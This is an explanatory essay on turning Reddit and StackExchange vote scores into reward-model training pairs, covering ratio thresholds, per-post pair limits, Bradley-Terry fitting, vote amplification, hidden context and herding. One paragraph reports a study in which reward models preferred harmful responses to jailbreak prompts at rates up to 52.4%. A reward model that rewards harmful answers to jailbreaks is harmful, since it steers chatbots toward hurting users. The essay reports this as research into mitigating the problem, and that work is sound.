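The main evidence for a minimum ratio of 2 is an experiment in Stanford's data card. The team trained FLAN-T5-xl, a language model with about 3 billion parameters, on pairs from the cooking subreddit askculinary. A version trained only on pairs with a ratio of 2 or more, with at most five pairs from each post, was more accurate than the comparison model on test pairs with a ratio below 3.5. The card reports "no real downsides" at higher ratios.

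The model therefore improved on close test pairs when the closest pairs were left out of its training data. Noise could explain this. If many labels for 12-to-11 pairs are arbitrary, a model trained on them may learn accidental features of those comments and judge other pairs less well. Removing those labels would then help even on the kind of pair that the threshold removed.

However, the team made two changes at once, and the limit of five pairs per post could also have caused the gain. According to the card, a model easily overfits when the same comment appears in many pairs. A popular post can contribute hundreds of pairs, so limiting them might improve accuracy even without a threshold. To separate the two effects, someone would need to train four models, with neither change, each change alone, and both, preferably on the same number of pairs.

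The result also comes from one subreddit with 45,710 training pairs. The test labels come from the same votes and later-comment rule as the training labels. A builder can probably discard a large share of SHP without losing accuracy at predicting SHP's labels. It isn't clear that 2 is the best ratio, or that the ratio caused the improvement.

### What close pairs are worth

A score threshold leaves fewer but more reliable labels, and a rough calculation shows when this helps. Suppose a feature of an answer's text slightly raises its chance of being preferred. If labels are right with probability q, the measured effect is only 2q − 1 times its true size, because each wrong label cancels a right one. The random noise in the total grows with the square root of the number of labels.

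Take 100 clean pairs with labels that are right 95% of the time. The signal is 100 × 0.90 = 90 and the noise is √100 = 10, a ratio of 9.0. The effect of adding 100 close pairs depends on how reliable they are:

| Accuracy of the added labels | Combined signal | Signal divided by noise |
|---|---|---|
| No pairs added | 90 | 9.0 |
| 60% | 110 | 7.8 |
| 69% | 128 | 9.1 |
| 77% | 144 | 10.2 |

Close pairs whose labels are right 60% of the time make the estimate worse, because training gives them the same weight as the clean ones. At 69% they make almost no difference, and above that they help. So even 4-to-2 pairs might be worth keeping if their labels are right 77% of the time, though that figure accounts only for chance, not for exposure or herding. Pairs at 90 to 89 are not worth keeping, because the probability that the leader is better is only about 0.53.

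Results on real data are mixed. Kim and colleagues skipped the usual filter and sampled 55,000 SHP pairs evenly across the four quarters of the score differences. They then used hard labels with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. On MT-bench, a set of test conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10, this lowered the score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 6.84 to 6.49 but raised that of a 2-billion-parameter model from 4.73 to 5.13.

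Kim and colleagues suggest that DPO may have learned to favor responses that were barely better than the alternatives, or even slightly worse. The larger model improved when they trained it on the same pairs with labels that reflected the size of the gap. The hard labels on close pairs are therefore a likely cause of the damage, and discarding those pairs is not the only remedy. But the researchers didn't train a version with a threshold, so the experiment doesn't show which remedy works better.

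Some evidence suggests that a threshold can also be too high. *AIR* (2025) used a language model to score responses, then built training sets of similar size from pairs with small gaps (1 point), moderate gaps (2 or 3) and large gaps (4 or more). Models trained with DPO on moderate gaps performed best, scoring an average of 1.29 points higher than those trained on small gaps and 5.42 points higher than those trained on large gaps. *AIR* attributes this to noise in the small gaps and overfitting on the large ones. Scores from one language model aren't votes, so these gap sizes and gains don't carry over to Reddit, but the result is a reason to doubt that pairs with the widest vote leads make the best training data.

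Pairs with a wide score gap often contain a good answer and a poor one, which a reward model can separate by obvious features such as effort or relevance. During RLHF, it has to rank responses from the same language model, which are probably much more alike. A reward model that has never trained on pairs of good answers may have little basis for ranking such similar responses. A threshold also makes preferences look stronger than they are, because it removes the pairs with close scores.

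A high ratio threshold removes informative close pairs along with noisy ones, because a pair with 1,200 and 1,000 votes has a lower ratio than a pair with 4 and 2. A rule that also considers the number of votes can keep close pairs from busy threads and drop those with only a few votes. However, the remaining close pairs come mostly from popular questions, so the reward model learns its finest distinctions mostly from popular topics.

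## Choosing how many pairs to take from each post

After filtering, a busy post may still have hundreds of eligible pairs, while a quiet one may have only one or two. A post with n comments has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so five comments make ten pairs and 50 make 1,225. One post with 50 comments can supply more pairs than a hundred posts with five comments each. Keeping every pair lets a few popular posts dominate the training data.

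### 1,225 pairs from 50 scores

The 1,225 pairs from 50 comments provide far less evidence than 1,225 independent comparisons would. Only 49 of the score differences are independent, because the differences between one comment and each of the others determine the remaining 1,176 by subtraction. In the five-comment thread, four differences determine all ten.

Errors repeat in the same way. Suppose the 25th-best of 50 comments gets an early burst of votes and finishes with the highest score. It wins all 49 of its pairs, and 24 of those labels are wrong. If paid raters had judged each pair separately, a mistake on one pair would not have affected the other 48 labels.

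Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022) show in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* that when comparisons are independent, the error in the estimated utilities shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of comparisons. Counting vote-based pairs overstates the number of independent comparisons. To see by how much, suppose the logarithm of each score equals the comment's utility plus a random error with variance σ², independent between comments. The difference between two comments' log scores then has error variance 2σ².

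The average of A's gaps to the other n − 1 comments has variance σ² + σ²/(n − 1), because A's own error is in every gap and doesn't average out. This is n/2 times the variance if the gaps were independent, which would be 2σ²/(n − 1). For 50 comments, the variance is 25 times as large, so a standard error that treats the gaps as independent would be five times too small, even before allowing for voters who influence one another.

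### What an extra pair adds

The same assumptions give a rough idea of how many pairs are worth taking. Suppose the builder wants to estimate how some feature of an answer, such as its length, affects its utility. Count the information in one randomly chosen pair as 1. A post with 50 comments then offers:

| Pairs taken | Labels | Information |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1 |
| Five that share no comment | 5 | 5 |
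| 25 that share no comment | 25 | 25 |
| All | 1,225 | 49 |

For a post with 50 comments, using only pairs that share no comment, as in Yang and Ma's random pairing for the Rasch model, keeps about half of the information with 2% of the labels. Keeping all the pairs recovers the other half, but training then counts 49 units of information as 1,225. Giving each pair a weight of 2/n, where n is the number of comments, corrects this by reducing the post's total weight to n − 1. This weighting is exact for a least-squares fit to the log scores and approximate for the Bradley-Terry loss.

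A pair from a new post is always worth a full unit and adds a new question, so it makes sense to take one pair from every available post before taking a second from any. Whether to take more than one pair per post depends mainly on how many posts there are.

### The published limits

| Recipe | Pairs from one post |
|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues | One |
| StackExchange Paired, from lvwerra | At most 10 |
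| SHP, from Stanford | Up to 1,225 in principle, with a limit of 5 in the card's experiment |
| Rosset and colleagues | All, but every question is equally likely to be sampled |

Askell and colleagues had millions of StackExchange questions, so taking one pair from each gave them enough data. This way, no answer appears in more than one pair, and a question with 50 answers counts no more than a question with two.

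The limit of 10 pairs per question in StackExchange Paired probably has little effect on most questions. A question needs at least six answers to have more than 10 pairs, and the StackExchange questions that Rosset and colleagues collected have about 3.4 answers on average.

Reddit threads vary much more. Stanford's card describes the number of comments per post as Pareto-distributed, so a small share of posts has a large share of the comments. Stanford's team therefore collected at most 50 comments from each post. One post could still supply 1,225 pairs while another supplies one, although the card notes that the selection rules keep the real maximum much lower.

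A version of SHP with at most five pairs per post remains in use. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) trains on a mixture that includes 93,301 SHP pairs, the same number that Dong and colleagues kept. These pairs make up about 12% of the mixture.

Even with a limit on pairs, a comment can appear in more than one. Five random pairs from a 50-comment post include a repeated comment 57% of the time, and five pairs from a five-comment post always do. In the five-comment thread, the later-comment rule leaves only C over B and D over B, and both labels depend on B's score of 40. If that score is low by chance, both labels may be wrong. A builder who wants independent errors can keep one of the two pairs at random, since choosing the one with the wider lead would favor comments whose scores are high by chance.

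Rosset and colleagues sample questions uniformly so that those with many answers don't dominate, then put all of a question's pairs into the same batch, the group of examples used for one training update. Questions with more pairs can still count for more, depending on how the loss is averaged. Averaging over all pairs in the batch gives a question with ten pairs ten times the weight of a question with one, while averaging within each question first gives them equal weight.

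### Batches, epochs and test sets

When a comment appears in several pairs, the reward model trains on it several times in a single epoch (one full pass over the data). Using every pair means training on each comment four times if a post has five comments (ten pairs), and 49 times if it has 50 (1,225 pairs). This repetition makes it easy for the model to memorize which comments win. Stanford's card therefore advises training for few epochs and cites OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which suggests only one. Hugging Face also used a single epoch for its StackExchange reward model. Limiting epochs helps less when the builder has kept every pair, since even one epoch then includes a lot of repetition.

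The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), keeps all pairs from one prompt in one batch, so the model learns from them in one update instead of returning to the same answers at scattered points in training. This can also save computation, because five answers need only five passes through the network if the program reuses each answer's reward, compared with 20 if it processes the ten pairs separately. StackExchange Paired shuffles all its pairs together, so a builder has to undo the shuffle to group them by question.

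Splitting pairs at random between training and test sets can let a model infer test labels from training labels. For example, if the training set contains A over C and C over D, and the test set contains A over D, a model that has memorized the two training labels can get the test label right without learning anything about good answers. In the five-comment thread, the other nine labels determine the tenth for six of the ten pairs, all except the four pairs of neighbors in the ranking. With 50 comments, the other labels determine the missing one for 96% of pairs.

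Stanford's team split SHP by post so that no comment could appear in both training and test data. They used 90% of each subreddit's posts for training, 5% for validation and 5% for testing.

### Why the labels never form a cycle

A test pair can leak in this way because the labels in a thread are always transitive, meaning that if A beats C and C beats D, then A beats D. Each comment has only one score, so the labels can't form a cycle in which A beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. Score thresholds and the later-comment rule only remove pairs, so they can't create a cycle either.

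People's preferences can form a cycle even when the labels don't. Suppose 100 readers rank three answers, X, Y and Z, and each upvotes only their favorite:

| Readers | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 35 | X, then Y, then Z |
| 33 | Y, then Z, then X |
| 32 | Z, then X, then Y |

In direct comparisons, 67 of 100 readers prefer X to Y, 68 prefer Y to Z and 65 prefer Z to X. The majority preference is a cycle, so no single utility per answer can describe it. But the vote totals are 35 for X, 33 for Y and 32 for Z, which produce the labels X over Y, Y over Z and X over Z. The third label contradicts the preference of 65 readers, and this conflict can't be detected from the dataset.

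Sun and colleagues report that earlier researchers questioned whether the Bradley-Terry model suits preference data, partly because it assumes that preferences are transitive. Pairs made from final scores can't show whether voters' preferences are transitive, because converting scores to pairs produces transitive labels whatever the voters thought.

If the builder counts only votes cast after both answers existed, an answer's total depends on which answer it is paired with. Suppose X appears first, then Y, then Z. Between the arrival of Y and the arrival of Z, X gets 30 votes and Y gets 5. After Z arrives, X gets 10, Y gets 20 and Z gets 15. X then beats Y by 40 to 25, Y beats Z by 20 to 15, and Z beats X by 15 to 10. This cycle might come from chance or a change in exposure, so it doesn't prove that the voters' preferences are cyclic, but a model with one fixed utility per answer doesn't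 fit those votes.

### Ford's condition

The lack of cycles causes a problem when estimating a separate utility for each comment. As Wu and colleagues explain, Ford showed in 1957 that the Bradley-Terry model, with the zero point of the utilities fixed, has a unique maximum-likelihood estimate if and only if, for every division of the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. Equivalently, if one draws an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser, one can follow the arrows from any item to any other.

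A single post with hard labels always fails this condition. If the highest-scoring comment is in one group and the rest are in the other, no comment in the larger group has beaten it. In the five-comment thread, arrows lead from A to every other comment and none lead back to A.

The estimates then grow without limit. Suppose the utilities of A, C, D, B and E are equally spaced in that order. The total loss on the ten labels falls as the spacing grows:

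| Gap between neighbors | Total loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.93 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.03 |

A wider gap always fits better, so no finite set of utilities is best. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, describe how the estimated probabilities then become exactly 0 or 1. Sports leagues usually avoid the problem because teams meet repeatedly and weaker teams sometimes win. Counting each upvote as a separate comparison would have a similar effect, and the gap between C and B would then be 0.83, as in the Poisson calculation.

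Another reason a collection of posts fails Ford's condition is that comments from different posts are never compared. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) explains that linking all the items through comparisons would still not be enough, since the condition also depends on which items won.

### What a shared reward model changes

A reward model calculates utilities from the text, using the same parameters for every post. Sun and colleagues trace this approach to Springall, who in 1973 treated utility as a weighted sum of an item's features.

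Disagreements between posts can now keep the estimates finite, as upsets do in sport. Suppose 100 posts each supply one pair of answers that differ only in whether they include a worked example. If the answer with the example wins 65 times, the best estimate of the example's value is log(65/35) = 0.62. Any one of these posts alone would give an infinite estimate. The pooled estimate is infinite only if the answer with the example wins all 100 times or loses all 100 times.

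A large neural network may have enough parameters to fit nearly every training label, partly by memorizing individual comments. Widening the gaps then keeps lowering the loss, much as it does within a single post. Stopping after one epoch limits how far the gaps grow, which is another reason for the advice to train briefly.

Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network's predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. They assume, among other things, that the true utility varies smoothly with the features of the text and that raters' biases are independent between comparisons. Pairs that reuse the same score violate the second assumption. It therefore seems safer to count posts than pairs when judging whether a vote dataset is large enough.

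### Rewards from different posts

Sharing parameters doesn't determine the overall level of reward for each post. The loss depends only on reward differences between answers within a post, so adding an amount g(question) to the reward of every answer still leaves it unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* accordingly describes a reward model as a proxy trained from comparisons rather than an absolute measuring device.

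This doesn't matter for the usual goal of RLHF, which is to maximize reward while staying close to the original language model. In Dong and colleagues' solution, each answer's probability is proportional to its original probability multiplied by exp(reward/η), where η sets how strongly the model is kept close to the original. Adding g(question) multiplies the weight of every answer to that question by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. The undetermined level does matter when someone compares rewards across questions, for example by discarding every answer with a reward below 2.

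Vote totals can't supply the missing comparisons, because the difference between a score of 90 on a busy post and 40 on a quiet one may reflect traffic more than quality. Sun and colleagues argue that comparing only answers to the same prompt has no inherent advantage and that comparisons across prompts can be better, but their argument concerns annotators who judge both answers. Two forum posts usually have different readers, with no record of who saw both.

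Rosset and colleagues do use answers from other posts, but for a different purpose. For each question, they find ten related questions and treat their answers as worse than any answer to the original. They pick popular answers more often so that the model can't identify the off-topic answer by its poor style. This raised the model's score for ranking the most upvoted answer near the top of a list from 31.2 to 64.3 out of 100. The lists contained about 40 off-topic answers of the same kind, so much of the gain probably comes from recognizing them. On the WebGPT comparisons, accuracy rose only to 55.7%. The method also doesn't determine the level of each post, because the model scores both answers as replies to the same question.

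Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, go further and pair stories that were not written for the same prompt. They collected stories from Douban, a Chinese website, and grouped them by genre label or author's column. They drew two stories from the same group, had the language model GPT-4o write a premise that could have led to both, and labeled the more popular story as preferred. After they removed pairs with very little reader activity, about 6,000 remained.

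The invented premise gives the two stories a common prompt, so the pair fits the Bradley-Terry formula, but it doesn't give them a common audience. Two stories in the same genre may have appeared years apart or received different promotion, and neither author wrote for that premise. Pairing stories from one author's column at least reduces differences in fame.

The paper is also inconsistent about what decides the label. Its introduction refers to upvotes, but its method description refers to the number of readers. If the method description is correct, the label records exposure, which other recipes are meant to remove from votes.

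Xia and colleagues tested the value of the Douban pairs by replacing them with the same number of machine-written pairs. They report that accuracy on their benchmark of 1,133 items fell from 75.0% to 73.9%. However, their results for the benchmark's five categories, weighted by the number of items in each, average 75.0% for both models. The model trained with the Douban pairs did better on creativity and fluency, and worse on coherence, characterization and relevance.

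## Treating many voters as one rater

Each pair gets one label, and the reward model trains on it as if one person had read both answers and chosen. In forum data, the label comes from many voters. In the five-comment thread, for example, the label for C over B comes from 128 net votes. Adding up votes makes a label more certain than any of the voters were and hides their disagreements.

### Why a majority is more certain than its members

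Suppose 20 people each vote for H or K, and each independently favors H with probability 0.6. A label from one voter would favor H with log-odds of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41.

When the majority of the 20 votes sets the label, H wins with at least 11 votes with probability 0.7553, K does so with probability 0.1275, and the rest are ties. Without the ties, the label favors H with probability 0.7553 / (0.7553 + 0.1275) = 0.856, or log-odds of 1.78. If the builder also requires a 2-to-1 lead, the winner needs at least 14 votes. H gets that many with probability 0.250 and K with probability 0.0065, so a label that meets this requirement favors H with probability 0.975, or log-odds of 3.65. The utility gap in this last case is nine times the gap in the first, although the voters' preferences are the same in all three.

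A 14-to-6 win for H is (0.6/0.4)^(14 − 6) times as likely as a 14-to-6 win for K, because the other factors in the two binomial probabilities cancel. The log-odds of a label therefore equal the lead in votes times the log-odds of a single vote, here 8 × 0.405 = 3.24. A 2-to-1 threshold requires a lead of at least 8 when there are 20 votes and at least 20 when there are 60, so the same ratio amplifies preferences more on posts with more votes.

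| Votes on the pair | Majority label favors H | Log-odds | Label with a 2-to-1 lead favors H | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.41 | 0.600 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.752 | 1.11 | 0.752 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 0.856 | 1.78 | 0.975 | 3.65 |
| 60 | 0.954 | 3.04 | 0.9998 | 8.80 |

With one or six votes the threshold changes nothing, since any majority is already at least 2 to 1.

The amplification does harm mainly because turnout varies greatly between posts. If every pair had the same number of votes, all rewards would be multiplied by roughly the same factor, and the setting that keeps the language model close to its original version (η in Dong and colleagues' formula) could be adjusted to compensate. Suppose voters on a busy history forum prefer answers that cite a source with probability 0.6, and voters on a quiet baking forum prefer answers that give exact weights with the same probability.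 With 60 votes per pair on the first forum and 6 on the second, a reward model trained on majority labels would assign 3.04 to a citation and 1.11 to exact weights, even though the two groups' preferences were equally strong.

With a very large number of voters, even a slight preference produces a near-certain label. If each of 10,000 voters favors H with probability 0.51, the majority favors H with probability 0.977, about the same as for 20 voters at 0.6 with a 2-to-1 threshold. The reward model receives the same hard label in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

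Amplification also removes most minority preferences from the data. Suppose 40% of people prefer K. If one paid rater judges each comparison, about 40% of the labels on such pairs favor K. With majority labels from 60 votes, 4.6% of the labels favor K, and with a 2-to-1 threshold, about one in 6,600 does.

### What happens to the logistic link

Suppose there is a third answer, M, and a single voter also prefers K to M with probability 0.6. If each voter follows the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds for H over M are 0.81, the sum of the log-odds for H over K and K over M. Majority labels from 20 votes give log-odds of 1.78 for each of those two pairs and 3.81 for H over M, slightly more than the sum of 3.56. The formula is now only an approximation, for the same reason that it failed in Hamilton and colleagues' longer game.

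An error of 7% would be tolerable, but mixing posts with different turnout causes a larger error in the opposite direction. If half of the comparisons get 6 votes and half get 60, the pooled labels have log-odds of 1.76 for each step but 2.99 for H over M, well below the 3.52 that the formula requires. This happens because each group of posts comes fairly close to a logistic curve, but the two curves differ in steepness, and an average of such curves isn't logistic.

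So the utilities a reward model learns from hard vote labels depend on the number of voters and the builder's threshold, as well as on the answers. In this example, they still rank H, K and M correctly because all the voters share one set of utilities, but the ranking can also change when voters' tastes differ.

### Voters with different tastes

Suppose half of the voters assign utilities of 4, 2 and 0 to answers X, Y and Z, and the other half value all three equally. Each voter follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the indifferent half choose at random. The log-odds in the table describe the choice of one voter drawn from the whole group.

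| Comparison | Voters with a preference | Indifferent voters | All voters | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.690 | 0.80 |
| Y over Z | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.690 | 0.80 |
| X over Z | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.741 | 1.05 |

The two steps add up to 1.60, but the log-odds for X over Z are only 1.05, so no single set of utilities reproduces all three figures. Because of the indifferent half, no answer can win more than 75% of the time, which compresses wide gaps more than narrow ones.

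The model's compromise depends on which pairs it trains on. With equal numbers of all three pairs, the best fit puts neighbors 0.63 apart. With only X–Y and Y–Z pairs, it puts them 0.80 apart, and with only X–Z pairs, the average gap between neighbors is 0.53. A filter that changes the mix of pairs therefore changes the learned utilities, even when it doesn't favor any voter. This doesn't happen when all voters share one utility and each label comes from one voter.

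### The Borda count

There is a general result on how the reward model handles disagreement, but it covers one idealized case. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell study preference learning with *hidden context* in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). Hidden context is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is one example, since the dataset pools labels anonymously.

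The learned utilities provably rank the alternatives by their Borda count, which is the probability that a rater prefers an alternative to another one, averaged over the other alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule in which voters rank the candidates and each candidate earns a point for every candidate ranked below it.

When a Bradley-Terry model fits its data as well as possible, each item's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An item with a higher fitted utility has a higher predicted number of wins, so it also has a higher actual number. In the example with X, Y and Z, X's actual win probabilities are 0.690 and 0.741, and its fitted ones are 0.652 and 0.779. Both pairs add up to 1.431.

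The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between uniformly random pairs, and a model that can assign any utility to each alternative. It adds a small penalty on large utilities so that a unique solution always exists, which keeps the estimates from growing without bound when Ford's condition fails.

The option that wins a Borda count may not be the one that benefits people most on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that asks customers of its college admissions chatbot whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. If 80% of the customers are well off and lose 1 unit of utility from the extra text, while the other 20% gain 10 units, mentioning the grant produces an average gain of 1.2 units. But 80% of comparisons go against mentioning it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

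Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility even if, for every pair, most raters choose the alternative with the higher average. They also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the average-utility ranking from comparisons alone, however many there are, because a comparison, like an upvote, doesn't record how much the rater cared.

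They do find that, under mild conditions, the learned ranking matches the average-utility ranking if people's deviations from the average utility are independent between alternatives and have the same distribution for each. Forum answers probably violate these assumptions often. A plain explanation may get a similar reception from everyone, while a sarcastic one delights some readers and annoys others.

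### Do vote totals follow the Borda count too?

Part of the theorem does carry over. The loss doesn't depend on where a label came from, so if a builder trains on every pair, the learned ranking follows how often each answer wins a label. But those wins now come from vote totals instead of individual comparisons, and vote totals needn't agree with the raters' Borda count. Take 100 readers with these rankings:

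| Readers | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40 | X, then Y, then Z |
| 35 | Z, then Y, then X |
| 25 | Y, then Z, then X |

In direct comparisons, 60 readers prefer Y to X and 65 prefer Y to Z, so Y has a Borda count of 0.625, compared with 0.475 for Z and 0.400 for X. A reward model trained on comparisons by randomly chosen readers would rank Y first, Z second and X third.

If each reader upvotes only a favorite, the totals are 40 for X, 35 for Z and 25 for Y, and the labels exactly reverse the Borda order. If each reader keeps the same ranking but upvotes the top two, the totals are 100 for Y, 60 for Z and 40 for X, and the labels match the Borda order.

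The totals equal the Borda count on average if each reader picks a cutoff at random, with every cutoff equally likely, and upvotes everything above it. With three answers, that means upvoting only the best one half of the time and the best two the other half, and the expected totals are 62.5, 47.5 and 40. Real readers have no reason to vote this way. People who upvote sparingly push the result towards a count of favorites, which puts an answer with a devoted following ahead of one that almost everybody considers good.

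The builder's filters also depart from the theorem. The pairs left by the later-comment rule or a score threshold are far from uniformly random, so an answer may be paired only with answers it outscored.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. This takes almost no effort on a forum, where a reader who wants H at the top can downvote K, its closest rival, despite thinking K is fine.

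### Detecting mixed tastes

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues train models that predict a distribution of utilities for each response instead of a single number. A wide distribution suggests that people disagree about the response. They use these distributions to calculate what share of the variation in utility the text explains.

They tested the method on HH-RLHF, in which raters judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. One version of the method gave an explained share of 0.89 for the helpfulness half, 0.77 for the harmlessness half and 0.53 for the two combined. This version detected the mixture without information on which standard applied to which pair.

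Mixing the two standards affected how often the reward model preferred harmful responses. A standard model trained on the helpfulness half preferred the harmful response for 52.4% of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. Training on the harmlessness half lowered this to 3.7%, and training on both halves gave 25.1%. When the researchers penalized responses with uncertain utilities, one version of their method reduced the 25.1% to 13.4%, but it was less accurate on helpfulness than the standard model (66.2% against 68.2%).

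This method would find much less disagreement in hard labels made from votes than there was among the voters. If voters split 60 to 40 and 60 of them vote on each pair, the labels split about 95 to 5. A builder would do better to look for disagreement in the votes before turning them into labels.

More recent work treats the voting rule as something to choose deliberately. Lambert points to a 2024 position paper he co-wrote with Conitzer and colleagues, which argues that social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective one, should guide the use of diverse human feedback. His lecture also cites Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1950, which shows that no voting rule can satisfy a few basic fairness criteria at once. There is therefore no neutral way to combine many voters into one rater. Someone who subtracts downvotes from upvotes and labels the higher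 total as preferred has chosen a voting rule, though probably without realizing it.

### Different people vote on each answer

So far we have assumed that the same readers judge every answer. In a real thread, each answer has its own voters, who chose to vote on it. Glenski and Weninger cite a rule of thumb that about 90% of a site's users only view content, 9% edit or vote, and 1% contribute something new. If that is roughly right, the labels come from a small and unusual group of users.

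Two answers to the same question can also draw votes from different groups. Suppose 900 beginners and 100 specialists read a plain answer and a technical one. Ninety beginners upvote the plain answer, and none vote on the technical one because they can't judge it. Ten specialists upvote the plain answer and 60 upvote the technical one. The plain answer wins by 100 to 60, even though the specialists, the only group able to judge both, gave the technical one six times as many votes. A reward model trained on many such threads would learn to favor whatever kind of answer the larger group feels able to judge.

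Some voters may have voted without judging the text. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* cites a finding by Glenski and colleagues that most Reddit users don't read the articles they vote on. Those articles are on other sites, so reading them takes an extra click. The problem is probably milder for comments, which are already on the page.

Voters on StackExchange can also see the author's reputation score and badges beside each answer. According to the same study, ordinary regression understates the effect of an author's gold badges on votes by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2. Badges influenced votes more than the reputation score did, and the size of the effect varied by community. The reward model normally sees only the text, so badges are also hidden context. If authors with badges share a recognizable style, the model can learn to reward that style even though the badges drew the votes.

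Reddit voters are not a representative sample of the public. Stanford warns that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries, but it has no demographic figures for the individual subreddits in SHP.

### The herding experiment

Even a representative crowd would not act like many separate raters if its members copied one another. High scores alone can't show whether voters are copying one another, because a comment with early upvotes may simply be good. The main evidence comes from *Social influence bias* (2013), a randomized experiment by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor on a news-aggregation site whose name they couldn't disclose. Over five months, they changed the displayed ratings of randomly chosen comments by adding one artificial upvote to some and one artificial downvote to others, and left the remaining comments alone for comparison. The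 experiment included 101,281 comments, according to MIT News.

The next person to view an upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it than if it had been left alone, and upvoted comments had final ratings 25% higher on average. Aral reports in *The Problem With Online Ratings* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that upvoted comments were also 30% more likely to reach a score of 10, on a site where the mean was 1.9.

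Artificial downvotes had no lasting effect on average. They attracted more downvotes, but even more upvotes, apparently from people who wanted to correct an unfair score. Herding appeared under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics, IT, fun or general news, so one correction for herding may not fit every subreddit.

An early upvote might raise the final score by attracting friendlier voters or by changing people's opinions. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team could examine both possibilities because it observed the same users repeatedly. The team found little evidence that the artificial votes attracted different types of people. The share of upvotes changed within groups of similar users, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

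Glenski and Weninger describe the site as ranking comments by recency instead of popularity. An extra upvote therefore didn't move a comment up the page, so the 25% increase mostly measures herding. In Bradley-Terry terms, a 25% higher score is a utility gain of log 1.25 ≈ 0.22 from a single arbitrary vote.

### Herding on Reddit and StackExchange

Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes, a program picked a new post and, separately, the newest comment on a rising post. It gave each one an upvote, a downvote or nothing, after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later, the program recorded the final score, and the researchers removed their own vote from it.

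| One artificial vote | Site in Muchnik and colleagues' study, comments | Reddit, posts | Reddit, comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upvote | 25% higher | 11% higher | No significant change in the mean |
| Downvote | No lasting effect | 5% lower | 37% lower |

The results for comments are almost the reverse of those in the earlier experiment. On Reddit, votes change both a comment's displayed score and its position. Glenski and Weninger suggest that in a large thread a single downvote may push a comment out of the 200 that readers see by default. If so, the 37% drop comes largely from lost exposure, and the experiment can't measure how much herding added to it.

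A 37% drop in score from one random vote corresponds to a utility loss of 0.47. That figure is an average over very uneven scores. A few comments with huge scores contribute much of the total, while most comments received no votes, so an ordinary comment has little score to lose. Preference datasets such as SHP start from popular posts, so they probably contain more of the comments for which an early vote matters. The size of the comment sample is unclear because the paper gives it as 96,486 in one place and 128,316 in another.

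Delay weakened the effect on comments. An upvote cast an hour after the program selected the comment made no significant difference. This gives some support to a Reddit option, introduced in 2013, that lets a subreddit's moderators hide comment scores for a set time after posting. Its purpose, as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review, is to curb "bandwagon voting". Hiding scores for the first hour or two would cover the period when a stray vote seems to matter most, but that vote could still move the comment up or down the page.

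*Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* used observational data from StackExchange and found that early votes influence later ones, though less than ordinary regression suggests.

A later study by Glenski and colleagues measured how far these influences together pull scores away from independent judgment. In an online game, people chose between two images without seeing scores or rankings. Across 400 pairs, Reddit scores did not predict their choices very well. The result may not hold for text, since images are easier to judge at a glance than answers, but the players made the kind of direct comparison that vote labels are supposed to stand in for.

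### What copying does to a majority

Herding changes how much evidence a large vote count provides. Researchers sometimes model it with a *Pólya urn*. For example, a bag starts with three tickets for H and two for K. Each voter draws a ticket, votes for the answer on it, and returns it with another ticket for the same answer. Each vote therefore makes later votes for that answer more likely.

Considered alone, each of these voters favors H with probability 0.6, exactly as in the first example. But their majorities are much less reliable:

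| Number of votes | Independent voters | Voters who follow the urn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Very many | Approaches 1 | Approaches 0.69 |

If voters are independent, a large enough crowd almost always picks H. In the urn model, chance differences in the early votes have a lasting effect, and K ends up ahead in about 31% of threads however many people vote. The score in such a thread can reach 9,000 to 6,000 in favor of K, the wrong answer, and no threshold on the number of votes would filter it out.

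The urn model overstates herding, since real voters also read the answers. Herding also reduces the amplification shown in the first table, so the utility gaps learned from real votes are probably smaller than independent voting would produce. Nobody can tell how much smaller they are for a particular thread, which makes the scale of the learned rewards harder to interpret.

Stanford's data card warns that SHP's labels may differ from the result of adding up users' independent votes, and it cites the 2013 experiment. Models trained on SHP may therefore not generalize to settings that combine preferences differently, such as a vote with hidden scores or a vote after discussion.

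### When the crowd's verdict is the target

Most of these objections apply only if the label is meant to predict an individual's choice. In its card for SHP, Stanford calls the labels "collective" preferences and contrasts them with the "individual" ones in HH-RLHF. A builder may want to predict which answer a cooking forum will put at the top, for example to help its members draft better answers. The forum's total is then the quantity of interest. For this purpose, it doesn't matter that the minority loses, since that is how the forum decides, or that few voters compared the two answers directly.

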